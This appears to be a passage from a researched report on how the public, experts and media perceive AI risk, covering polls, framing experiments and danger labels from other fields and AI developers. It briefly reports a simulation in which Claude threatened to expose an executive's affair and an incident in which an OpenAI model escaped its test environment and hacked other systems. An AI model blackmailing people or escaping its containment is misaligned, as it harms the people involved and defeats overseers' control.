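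That 19-point range comes partly from differences between the proposals, not only from wording. The 78% preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation, and the 59% supported national-security testing of the most capable models. The survey also used panels that anyone can join. Roser excluded such polls from his comparison because they can be badly inaccurate. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a random sample, 3% did.

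A better test is to keep a proposal the same and change what it is up against. The institute did this with two bans:

| Proposal | Share choosing the ban over no AI rules | Share choosing the ban over safety rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban AI systems more powerful than today's | 63% | 21% |
| Ban local data centres | 57% | 38% |

These voters' answers may be consistent. Someone who likes safety rules best, a ban second and no rules least would choose the ban in the first column and reject it in the second. A majority for a ban may therefore mean only that the pollster left out the option people wanted most. A ban could win majority support in the same way after an alarming announcement, if the public debate offers only a choice between banning a model and doing nothing.

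### Are the public more worried than experts?

Experts do not seem much calmer than the public. Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi study in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds, 272 experts judged 24 AI risks over the next five years, assuming that nobody added AI-specific safeguards.

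The experts put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5%. Dangerous capabilities and competition between developers or states had the highest average severity, and weapons and cyberattacks were also in the top five. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Even with practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%, including dangerous capabilities as well as unemployment and inequality.

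These figures look enormous partly because "catastrophe" includes not only a million deaths but also a loss of $100 billion or severe damage to democracy. Saeri and colleagues point out that some of their risk categories overlap, so the 18 risks aren't independent. If they were, and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 85% (1 − 0.9^18). Saeri and colleagues also treat the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies. People willing to spend three rounds rating the dangers of AI may be more worried than their peers.

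The study can't show whether the public overestimates the danger, because experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe that might be purely financial, while voters said whether extinction was likely. The closest expert figure for extinction is about 3% this century, which Saeri and colleagues cite from an earlier forecasting tournament. A voter who thinks extinction is likely puts the risk far above that, but one who is only "somewhat concerned" may not.

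Experts and the public both worry about people misusing AI, and both want outsiders to hold developers to account. The experts gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for reducing the risks, but thought users and the general public were most exposed to them.

### Who spreads alarm about AI

Public statements by a few famous people may have started what Kasperson and colleagues call amplification in the case of AI risk. Researchers who applied the amplification framework to Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 found that users associated AI risk mostly with human extinction, an idea that became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. The researchers attributed the change to experts' public statements, not to any actual disaster. In December 2014, for example, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race.

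If they are right, experts both assessed AI risk and helped make it a public issue. But the timing alone doesn't prove that experts were responsible, because books, films and advances in AI could have prompted both their warnings and the tweets. Twitter users also differ from the general public, and the data end four years before ChatGPT's release.

Journalists seem to have less control over what readers discuss than one might expect. In *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, Kim and Jung (2025) collected 56,468 articles on generative AI from South Korea's largest news portal, along with the most popular comments on them, 68,393 in all. The material ran from January 2023 to June 2024, and a language model sorted it into topics. The articles were mostly about business, robots, chipmakers and shares, while commenters wrote about short selling, smartphones, the regulation of games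 and losses on cryptocurrency.

Kim and Jung then measured how closely the wording of each topic resembled descriptions of 22 AI risks. The closest match was cybersecurity for news articles (0.576, where 1 means identical) and misuse for comments (0.507). They conclude that the media amplified some risks but that this had limited influence on the public.

That conclusion is plausible, but the scores are a poor measure of fear. "AI will take our jobs" and "AI will never take our jobs" use nearly the same words, so they would score about the same. Kim and Jung treat scores below 0.5 as not meaningful, yet their claim that commenters worried about jobs rests on a score of 0.483. They acknowledge that they had no fully objective way to measure amplification and that the articles influence the comments below them.

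News coverage of AI doesn't necessarily dwell on catastrophe. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used an AI model to find and classify the harms in 12,385 English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Social, economic or environmental harm appeared in 25% of articles in Israel and up to 45% in South Africa, with the other countries in between. The category that includes both dangerous capabilities and ordinary malfunctions appeared in 21% of articles in Israel, 20% in the United States, and fewer elsewhere. The sample predates the warnings of 2026 and omits many paywalled articles.

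Two outlets can also use the same term for different AI risks. Malicious use appeared in 43% of the articles from right-wing American outlets and 36% of those from left-wing ones. On the right it often meant officials using AI to suppress conservative views, and on the left it meant extremists using AI to spread their ideas. In coverage of AI safety, Allaham and colleagues found that right-wing outlets wrote about human extinction and left-wing outlets wrote about chatbots with easily broken safeguards. Readers on both sides could tell a pollster that they were worried about AI safety but have different dangers in mind.

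### Why a rise in worry after a warning proves little

Suppose people who have read a warning about a new AI model are more worried than those who haven't. The warning may have worried them, but worried people are also more likely to read warnings.

People who already worry about AI may be more likely to read a warning about it, and this alone can produce a large gap in worry between readers and non-readers. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people are already worried about AI, and that 40 of those 60 read the warning, along with 10 of the other 40. If the warning changes nobody's mind, 40 of the 50 readers are worried (80%), compared with 20 of the 50 non-readers (40%). A survey taken afterwards would show a 40-point difference that the warning did not cause.

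Surveying the same people before and after a warning shows whether they changed their minds, but other events in between, such as layoffs, cyberattacks or the arrival of a new chatbot at work, may have influenced them. Counting articles doesn't solve this problem, since editors may run more stories about AI because readers are already anxious. Kim and Jung cite research finding that, among popular YouTube videos, those that emphasised AI's threat to society tended to attract more views and comments, so audience demand may partly explain why alarming stories are produced. To isolate the effect of a warning, researchers have to decide at random who sees it.

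## Experiments on how the public responds to descriptions of AI danger

Several teams have randomly assigned people to read different texts about AI. A few pages of warnings can make people think worse of AI within an hour, while human-like wording alone makes almost no difference. Support for regulation seems to change less than opinions of AI do.

### The distraction claim

AI is already harming people through biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation. Critics argue that extinction warnings, which they consider speculative but gripping, draw limited attention, research money and officials' time away from these documented harms. Some add that this suits technology companies. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent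 cultural imposition* reports a similar warning from Britain's House of Lords that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. If the critics are right, one alarming announcement could lead regulators to overreact to one danger and underreact to several others.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 people in each of the United States and Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines and their opening lines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.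 Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

The table shows the effect of the catastrophic headlines, in points on each scale. An asterisk marks effects that were still statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
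| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects were real, three or four would probably pass the usual 5% test by luck. The only sign of distraction, the fall of 0.42 in May, narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). The larger June experiment found a small change in the opposite direction. Even after reading about catastrophe, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

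This is good evidence against a large distraction effect on individual opinion. But people can rate two dangers as serious without giving up anything, whereas a regulator with 20 inspectors has to decide where to send them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes much the same distinction, saying that the experiments don't settle how extinction warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

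*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes further and calls the distraction claim largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because attention to both could have grown as AI became more prominent, and attention to immediate harms might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

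### Wording and content

Critics also object to human-like descriptions of AI, arguing that phrases such as "the model thinks" lead people to misjudge what AI can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 815 Americans who had no background in computing. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right.

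Four groups read neutral explainers about either large language models or recommendation systems, in human-like or mechanical wording. The human-like version of one article states that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", which the mechanical version replaces with "the mechanisms behind them". Both versions give the same facts, so the experiment tests the effect of framing.

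Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 8 in favour of "no effect" means the data are eight times as probable if the wording makes no difference as if it makes some. Anything below 3 counts as inconclusive. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes. The factor was 8.2 for AI's overall effect on society and 7.1 for fear of losing control. For language models alone, the result for fear of losing control was inconclusive (1.9), so the wording could still have a small effect there.

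A fifth group of 97 people read explicit warnings. Their packet contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a New York Times article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on a simulation in which its model Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair. Their answers changed much more:

| Subject of the questions | Before the warnings | After the warnings | Change | Change in the four neutral groups |
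| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How positive AI's effect on society is | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| How much safety testing can achieve | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Whether humans may lose control of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |
| Whether AI will replace human workers | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.01 to +0.02 |

The first three scales span four points, so a change of 0.40 is a tenth of the range. The Bayes factor for a real change was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The warnings hardly changed how much people blamed users or developers for harms.

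The warnings of catastrophe probably made people more afraid of losing control of AI than people in the neutral groups were. Agreement with statements about losing control fell in every group, but it fell least among people who had read the warnings. It probably fell because Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after. The earlier questions were mild, such as whether people might rely too much on AI, and the later ones were extreme, such as whether humans might become unable to turn it off. Hou and colleagues tested only the change within the warned group, which they classed as inconclusive.

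Answers to the questions on safety testing also changed, but on these questions confidence rose in all four neutral groups and fell in the warned one, so the true effect of the warnings may be larger than 0.32. In the break-even test, less confidence in safety testing lowers e, the share of the loss that a rule would prevent. Someone who now thinks that disaster is more likely and testing is less useful won't necessarily support mandatory tests more. Hou and colleagues didn't ask about policy, so nobody knows which change would have affected views on it more.

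The comparison with the neutral groups also doesn't isolate the effect of alarming presentation, because the people who read the warnings learned things that the others didn't, including the result of the blackmail simulation. Some of them may have become more worried because they knew more.

### From worry to support for rules

An experiment in May 2024 with 3,165 Americans included a question on regulation. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI for health, jobs, safety and education. Another read an article of similar length on the risks in the same areas, and a control group read only a brief definition of AI. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

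The article on risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points and their support for its further development by 0.67, but raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21. The article on benefits raised expectations by 0.40, half as much as the article on risks lowered them, and barely changed views on regulation. Reading about risks therefore changed how people saw AI much more than it changed their support for regulating it.

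This may be partly because support for regulation was already high and had little room to rise. Another possibility is that people who turn against AI would rather have less of it than have a federal agency supervise it.

The comparison is flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skip. This left 829 people in the benefits group, 877 in the risks group and 1,330 in the control group. If the groups started out equal in size, the two reading groups lost about a third of their members relative to the control group, and those who stayed were probably more patient or more interested. The results are also weak evidence of how people would respond to a model that builds exploits, because the article on risks was about everyday matters such as students no longer learning to write.

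The length of the message also seems to matter. In an earlier experiment that used single sentences and pictures, support for developing AI was 58% without a message, 59% after a hopeful one and 55% after one that mentioned the end of humanity. People who see only a headline about a dangerous model may respond more like the participants in that experiment than like those in an experiment that used a full article.

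### Making a danger feel personal

People find it hard to imagine how a disaster that has never happened would affect their own lives. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built an AI system that helps people write a story about how an event would affect them. Participants described their circumstances, and the system wrote an opening and suggested continuations as they typed. The experiments covered cuts to science funding (1,007 participants) and a cyberattack on satellites (894), so they concern distant risks in general, not dangerous AI.

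Ashkinaze and colleagues compared these participants with people who read an expert-written story on the same subject and with people who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. They reported the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary:

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite cyberattack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
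| How close the risk felt | Expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.54 would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to above about 70% of it, and an effect of 0.16 would move them above about 56%. Both risks came to feel closer by almost the same amount, but only the satellite stories changed policy views much.

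Familiarity may explain some of this. In the science-funding experiment, people who knew little about the subject became more supportive, while the views of those who knew more hardly changed. Most people know very little about capability evaluations, so a vivid personal story about a dangerous model could change their policy views a great deal. However, Ashkinaze and colleagues also changed their measures between the experiments, from two policy questions to seven sliders. The finer measures may have picked up effects that the first experiment missed.

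### Why worried people may still do nothing

Campaigners want to know which message will get people to sign a petition or call a politician. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Respondents saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each.

Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Human extinction ranked last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. This fits the low salience of AI among voters who expect it to cause extinction, but the method only ranks messages against each other, so it cannot show whether any of the 18 would have led people to act. The study had no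 control group and did not count signatures or calls.

Because each theme had only three messages, one unpopular message could also greatly lower a theme's average score. The mental-health theme scored poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt reality. Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often.

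The researchers came from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they say openly that they want to mobilise the public to demand regulation. They hope that everyday harms will prompt rules, such as independent audits, that later help to prevent catastrophes. That aim explains why they looked for the message that most motivates people rather than the one that best informs them, but it doesn't invalidate their data.

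In their focus groups, people cared deeply about losing their jobs but seldom connected this with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. People turn worry into political action only if they think politics can help, and a warning can weaken that belief. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a person's willingness to act is her worry, on a scale of ten, multiplied by her estimate of the chance that acting will help. If a warning raises her worry from 4 to 6 but cuts that estimate from 30% to 15%, her willingness falls from 1.2 to 0.9. The loss of faith in safety testing among Hou and colleagues' readers could have this effect.

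People can also support rules without much fear. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August where conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI risk. Participants in the first round supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Warnings from the heads of AI companies were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Both groups then found catastrophic risk more plausible.

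An actual event may well persuade people who distrust the person giving the warning. But the groups were small, and Engagious was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes, or the different participants, could explain the difference between the rounds.

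### A description that calms people

Presentation can also reduce fear. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (May 2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, then adding that it isn't aware or conscious like humans are. In interviews and focus groups, the remark about consciousness seemed to reassure people who had argued that AI might one day take over. The institute warns that it may also make AI seem objective and free of error.

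*Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is a toolkit for advocates and organisers from the FrameWorks Institute, which wants people to see AI regulation as a matter of social justice. Its main evidence is three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults, run between July 2022 and March 2023. FrameWorks compared people who read messages, mostly about bias, with people who read nothing. Explaining AI in terms of the data that goes in and the results that come out helped dispel the idea that AI is unbiased.

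These experiments provide evidence about bias, but they did not measure fear of an AI takeover. The evidence that the definition calms that fear comes from the interviews and focus groups, which had no control group and only six people in each discussion. If the effect is real, it is worrying, because a model can write a working exploit without being conscious. A true statement about consciousness would then encourage underreaction by reassuring people about a danger that doesn't depend on consciousness.

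### One reading on one day

Almost all these experiments measured opinions within minutes of participants reading the descriptions. If, for illustration, half of an effect disappeared each week, the 0.40 fall in ratings of AI that Hou and colleagues found would shrink to 0.025 after four weeks, long before most legislatures could vote on a new law. If the effect instead lasts for months, it could influence an election. To find out how long it lasts, researchers would need to ask the same people again later, preferably without reminding them of what they read.

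Small effects may also build up. Hou and colleagues point out that human-like language could affect people who encounter it every day, even if one packet of articles makes no difference. But people might instead get used to it, so multiplying the effect of one article by the number a person sees in a year would be a poor way to estimate the effect of a year's reading.

Outside the laboratory, people also dispute warnings. For example, when a developer announces a dangerous capability, a rival may call the announcement marketing, and a security researcher may say that the older model could already do the same thing. Most participants in these experiments read only one side. An experiment that presented both sides would show whether the reply cancels the warning, divides the audience or adds to the alarm. The theories of Kasperson, Kuran and Sunstein, and Kahan differ on which result to expect.

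None of these teams gave people the same capability result under two labels or varied the stated odds of a disaster. Their experiments therefore did not test the most specific predictions about AI announcements, which concern catastrophic framing and the neglect of low probabilities. Experiments on legislators are needed to show whether officials respond as the public does.

### More worried or better informed?

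A rise in concern may bring people's estimates of a danger closer to what the evidence supports, so it isn't necessarily an error. None of these experiments checked whether people's estimates became more accurate. The comprehension test in Hou and colleagues' experiment showed that people had understood the articles, but it didn't show whether they had drawn sensible conclusions from them.

Descriptions of AI danger can also persuade people while making their beliefs less accurate. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present-day harm, such as suicides linked to chatbots, "regardless of how common they may be", to use the availability heuristic. Such stories may well make AI more salient, but they would also leave people with a worse idea of how often such deaths occur, unless they learn the numbers too.

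Researchers could test whether a description helps people judge danger accurately by describing two models, one that helps attackers a great deal and one that helps them no more than a search engine does. Suppose people start with a concern of 4 out of 10 about both. If a frightening label raises concern to 6 for both, people are no better at telling the models apart. If a plain account of how much each model helps attackers raises concern about the dangerous model to 7 and lowers it to 3 for the other, people have become much better at telling them apart. Yet average concern rises by two points with the label and by only one with the plain account, so an experimenter who measured only concern would conclude that the label worked better.

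## Names, danger levels and repeated warnings in other fields

Hardly anyone has tested AI danger labels in this way, but software engineers, food regulators, security officials, health agencies and weather forecasters have labelled dangers for decades, and researchers have studied how people respond to the labels.

### Software flaws with names and logos

Security databases usually identify software flaws by number. In 2014, teams at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found a flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that many websites use to encrypt traffic. Attackers could use it to read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. The database entry is CVE-2014-0160, but Codenomicon called the flaw Heartbleed and gave it a website and a logo of a bleeding heart. According to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020),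 an estimated 24–55% of popular encrypted websites were vulnerable.

The name spread quickly. SoS-VO's *Heartbleed*, a summary from a security research network, cites a Pew survey from the following weeks in which 64% of internet users had heard of the flaw and 39% had taken steps to protect their accounts. Only 29% felt their personal information was at risk, so some people must have acted without feeling threatened, perhaps because changing a password is easy.

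CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates repairs of software flaws, points out in its disclosure guide that naming a flaw does not make it technically more dangerous. But the publicity can force software makers to give the flaw higher priority, which CERT/CC says is "maybe" good for security.

The security company Secunia compared Heartbleed with two later OpenSSL flaws, as reported in The Register's *Start stockpiling tinned beans and ammo* (2015). More than 100 companies patched 600 products for Heartbleed within 40 days. A June flaw led to patches for 800 products. An August flaw led to patches for only 75, although Secunia's research director considered it about as severe as Heartbleed. He blamed media hype for the difference. But the June flaw had no famous name and still led to more patches than Heartbleed. Software makers may have been watching OpenSSL closely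 in June and lost interest by August, in which case timing mattered as well as the name.

It is also hard to say whether Heartbleed got more attention than it deserved. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 5.0 out of 10, a medium rating under the rules then in use, yet *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) counts it among the critical flaws. The basic score measures how hard a flaw is to exploit and what damage that could do, but not how likely anyone is to try. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) cites research finding that patching flaws only because they scored high worked no better than patching at random. If 5.0 was too low, the name helped correct an underreaction that the score would have encouraged.

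In *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures*, Heng, Ma and colleagues (2024) examined 312 software flaws by hand and found that the reaction of software makers and developers did not depend on severity.

The evidence on lasting effects is mixed. In Axios' *How Heartbleed turned vulnerabilities into brands* (2019), a practitioner reports that his team rarely finds Heartbleed or other branded flaws any more, but still finds "boring old MS08-067 and MS17-010 all the time". However, MS17-010 also got plenty of publicity under another name when criminals used it in the worldwide WannaCry attack of 2017, which weakens the comparison. Red Hat, a software company, points to a 2017 scan that found more than 200,000 devices still vulnerable to Heartbleed. It worries that a stream of silly names will waste engineers' time or make the public numb to serious problems.

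Publicity also works better for some steps than for others. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues found in 2014 that the biggest websites patched Heartbleed within about two days, but only around a tenth of vulnerable sites replaced their security certificates within a month. Patching alone was not enough, because attackers might already have stolen the keys. The researchers then wrote directly to the operators of some machines that were still vulnerable, and these operators patched nearly 50% more often than those who received no message. A plain message to people who can fix a problem may therefore prompt action that a famous name does not.

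These findings suggest that a memorable name for a dangerous AI capability would attract attention. They are a poor guide to whether anything useful would follow, because Heartbleed came with a repair that anyone could install. Most people who hear that a model can help build weapons can't fix the problem themselves, so they are more likely to demand that the government act.

### Labels on genetically modified food

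Opponents of mandatory labels on genetically modified (GM) food argued that shoppers would take any label as a warning because the government required it. In 2014 the economists Marco Costanigro and Jayson Lusk tested this in experiments and found little evidence that seeing the labels made people more worried about the technology.

In July 2016 Vermont became the first American state to require labels on GM food. Jane Kolodinsky and Lusk compared surveys from before and after the labels appeared, in Vermont and in the rest of the country. They reported in 2018 that opposition to GM food had fallen by 19% in Vermont relative to elsewhere. They suggest that a label gives shoppers a sense of control. This fits the older research on dread, in which people are more tolerant of risks they choose.

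Vermont is one small state, and its residents had just been through a long political argument about GM food. The label was also a short factual statement, such as "produced with genetic engineering". A skull symbol or the words "high risk" would probably have had a different effect. These results are American, so they do not explain why European governments restricted GM crops.

Lusk has also shown that public support for a label can mean little. In a January 2015 survey, about 80% of Americans supported mandatory labels on food containing DNA, which is in almost all food. Large majorities in favor of publishing AI safety tests may likewise include many people who would not know how to interpret the results.

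The Vermont finding suggests that disclosure need not frighten people, even about an unfamiliar technology. But disclosure may reassure people only if they can avoid the product, as shoppers who dislike GM corn can by buying another brand. A cyberattack that an AI model made possible can harm people who never use the model.

### The colour-coded terrorism alert

In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September, the US government introduced a terrorism alert system with five levels: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). The national level never fell below yellow in the system's nine years. It rose to orange five times, all in 2002 and 2003. Officials used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there uncovered a plot to blow up airliners.

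The two lowest colours were useless in practice because no official wanted to choose them. An official who lowered the alert to green just before an attack would have ruined their career, while leaving it at yellow was safe for them. Yellow, labelled "Elevated", therefore became the normal level.

A change of colour also gave people little to act on. Officials often could not say where or how an attack might come, so they told the public to be vigilant and carry on as usual. When they suggested specific preparations in February 2003, shoppers bought up duct tape and plastic sheeting to seal their homes against gas, and comedians mocked the advice. The US Conference of Mayors estimated in March 2003 that cities were spending an extra $70 million a week on security, although this included precautions connected with the war in Iraq.

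The political scientists Jacob Shapiro and Dara Kay Cohen argued in 2007 that an alert has to persuade people to take costly precautions. It can do this by giving them specific information or by relying on their trust in whoever issued it. Shapiro and Cohen thought the colour code had failed on both counts.

People distrusted the alerts partly because they suspected political motives. The sociologist Robb Willer found in 2004 that President Bush's approval rating rose by an average of 2.75 points in the week after a terrorism warning. This does not show that anyone issued a warning to win votes, and the events behind the warnings might have caused the rise. But Tom Ridge, a former Secretary of Homeland Security, wrote in 2009 that colleagues had pressed him to raise the alert level just before the 2004 election and that he had wondered whether their reason was political.

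The department replaced the colours in April 2011 with alerts that describe a particular threat, recommend what to do and expire on a set date. The old problem partly returned when the department added a vaguer notice for general threats, called a bulletin, in December 2015 and then renewed it repeatedly.

AI developers publish criteria for their danger levels, so those levels are less vague than the colours were. But they could lose meaning in a similar way. A capability threshold stays fixed while models improve, so once one frontier model has crossed it, most later ones probably will too. A label that applies to every new model no longer helps anyone tell which ones need special attention.

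### Pandemic phases

On 11 June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) raised its alert for swine flu, a new strain of influenza, to phase 6, the highest. The top phases measured only how far a virus had spread, so even a virus that caused mild illness could reach phase 6. Phase 5 required sustained outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region, and phase 6 required an outbreak in another region as well.

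Margaret Chan, the WHO's director-general, called the pandemic moderate in severity on the day she announced phase 6. But phase 6 was the top of the scale, which people usually take to mean the worst, and many heard it as a forecast of mass death.

The label also had practical effects, because some governments' contracts with vaccine makers took effect at phase 6. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than 6 million people. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused health authorities, including the WHO, of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. Critics also noticed that the WHO's website had associated pandemics with "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" until May 2009, when staff removed the phrase. The WHO replied that the phrase had never been part of its formal definition.

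In 2011, an outside committee that reviewed the WHO's response reported that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing. It criticised the phases as needlessly complex and said the WHO lacked a consistent way to describe severity.

The label cannot explain all of France's unused vaccine. France ordered enough to give 47 million people two doses each because nobody yet knew that one would be enough, and many people then refused the vaccine. The pandemic was also more severe than it first seemed. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but researchers led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated in 2012 that the true figure was between 151,700 and 575,400.

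A bureaucratic name may have led governments to underreact early in the Covid-19 pandemic. On 30 January 2020 the WHO declared a "public health emergency of international concern", then its highest formal alarm. Many governments did much more after 11 March, when the WHO called the outbreak a "pandemic", a term with no legal force. Cases were also rising fast by then, so it is impossible to say how much difference the word made.

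The WHO's measure of spread is probably the closest parallel to AI danger levels, because people mistook it for a measure of severity. AI developers mostly measure what a model can do, and people may mistake that for how likely the model is to hurt them.

### What AI developers' danger levels mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The framework is meant to prevent what OpenAI calls severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. High capability would add to existing dangers, while Critical capability would create a new kind of danger.

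The label "High" covers very different abilities. A model is High in biology if it gives someone with basic training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical weapon than the tools available in 2021. It is High in self-improvement if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The second ability might speed up dangerous progress, but it does not directly help anyone kill people.

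Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in 2023, modelled loosely on laboratory biosafety levels, where a higher number means stricter containment of a more dangerous germ. At first, an ASL could refer either to a model or to the safeguards around it. Since October 2024 it has referred only to safeguards, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The current policy, in force since July 2026, uses ASLs only for protections that already exist. It defines dangerous capabilities in phrases instead, such as "Novel chemical/biological weapons production".

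The last column of this table gives plausible misreadings, since researchers have not tested how lay readers understand these labels.

| Label | What it measures | What it triggers | Possible misreading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's High, in cybersecurity | Whether a model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Security controls during development and safeguards before release | An attack is highly likely |
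| OpenAI's Critical, in cybersecurity | Whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | There is an emergency, or nobody should ever release the model |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 | The protections around a model, such as filters on requests and security against theft | Nothing further, because it is itself the response | The model is safer than one at ASL-2 |
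| Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons | Whether a model can replace scarce experts for a well-funded team | ASL-3 or stronger protections for more uses, and advice to policymakers | The model has designed a new weapon |

The "Critical" label was first tested in practice in August 2026, with OpenAI's model Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities. Constantin's headline the same day, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026), described this possible capability as a risk. A day later, iClarified's headline, *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026), omitted the uncertainty, although its summary kept it.

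The doubt lasted less than four weeks. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra, the company's first Critical model and the most capable it had made widely available. OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards and limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

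The label "Critical" describes a model's ability, not the danger that remains once safeguards are in place, which is why a company might sell a model it calls Critical. Readers could reasonably find this confusing, and OpenAI has added to the confusion by changing its scale. In the 2023 version, OpenAI used the same words for risk before and after safeguards, and it could release a model only if the score after safeguards was "medium" or lower. Someone who remembers that rule might think the company broke it with Astra, but the rule applied to risk after safeguards, while Astra's label describes its ability.

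A more capable model can be less dangerous if its safeguards are better. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse each of two models, one rated High and the other Critical. The High model's safeguards stop 90% of them, and each of the remaining 100 has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, for an average of one disaster a year. The Critical model's safeguards stop 99%, and each of the remaining ten has a 5% chance, for an average of one disaster every two years. The Critical model is half as dangerous to the public even though it is five times as useful to an attacker who gets through, provided the safeguards work as well as the developer thinks.

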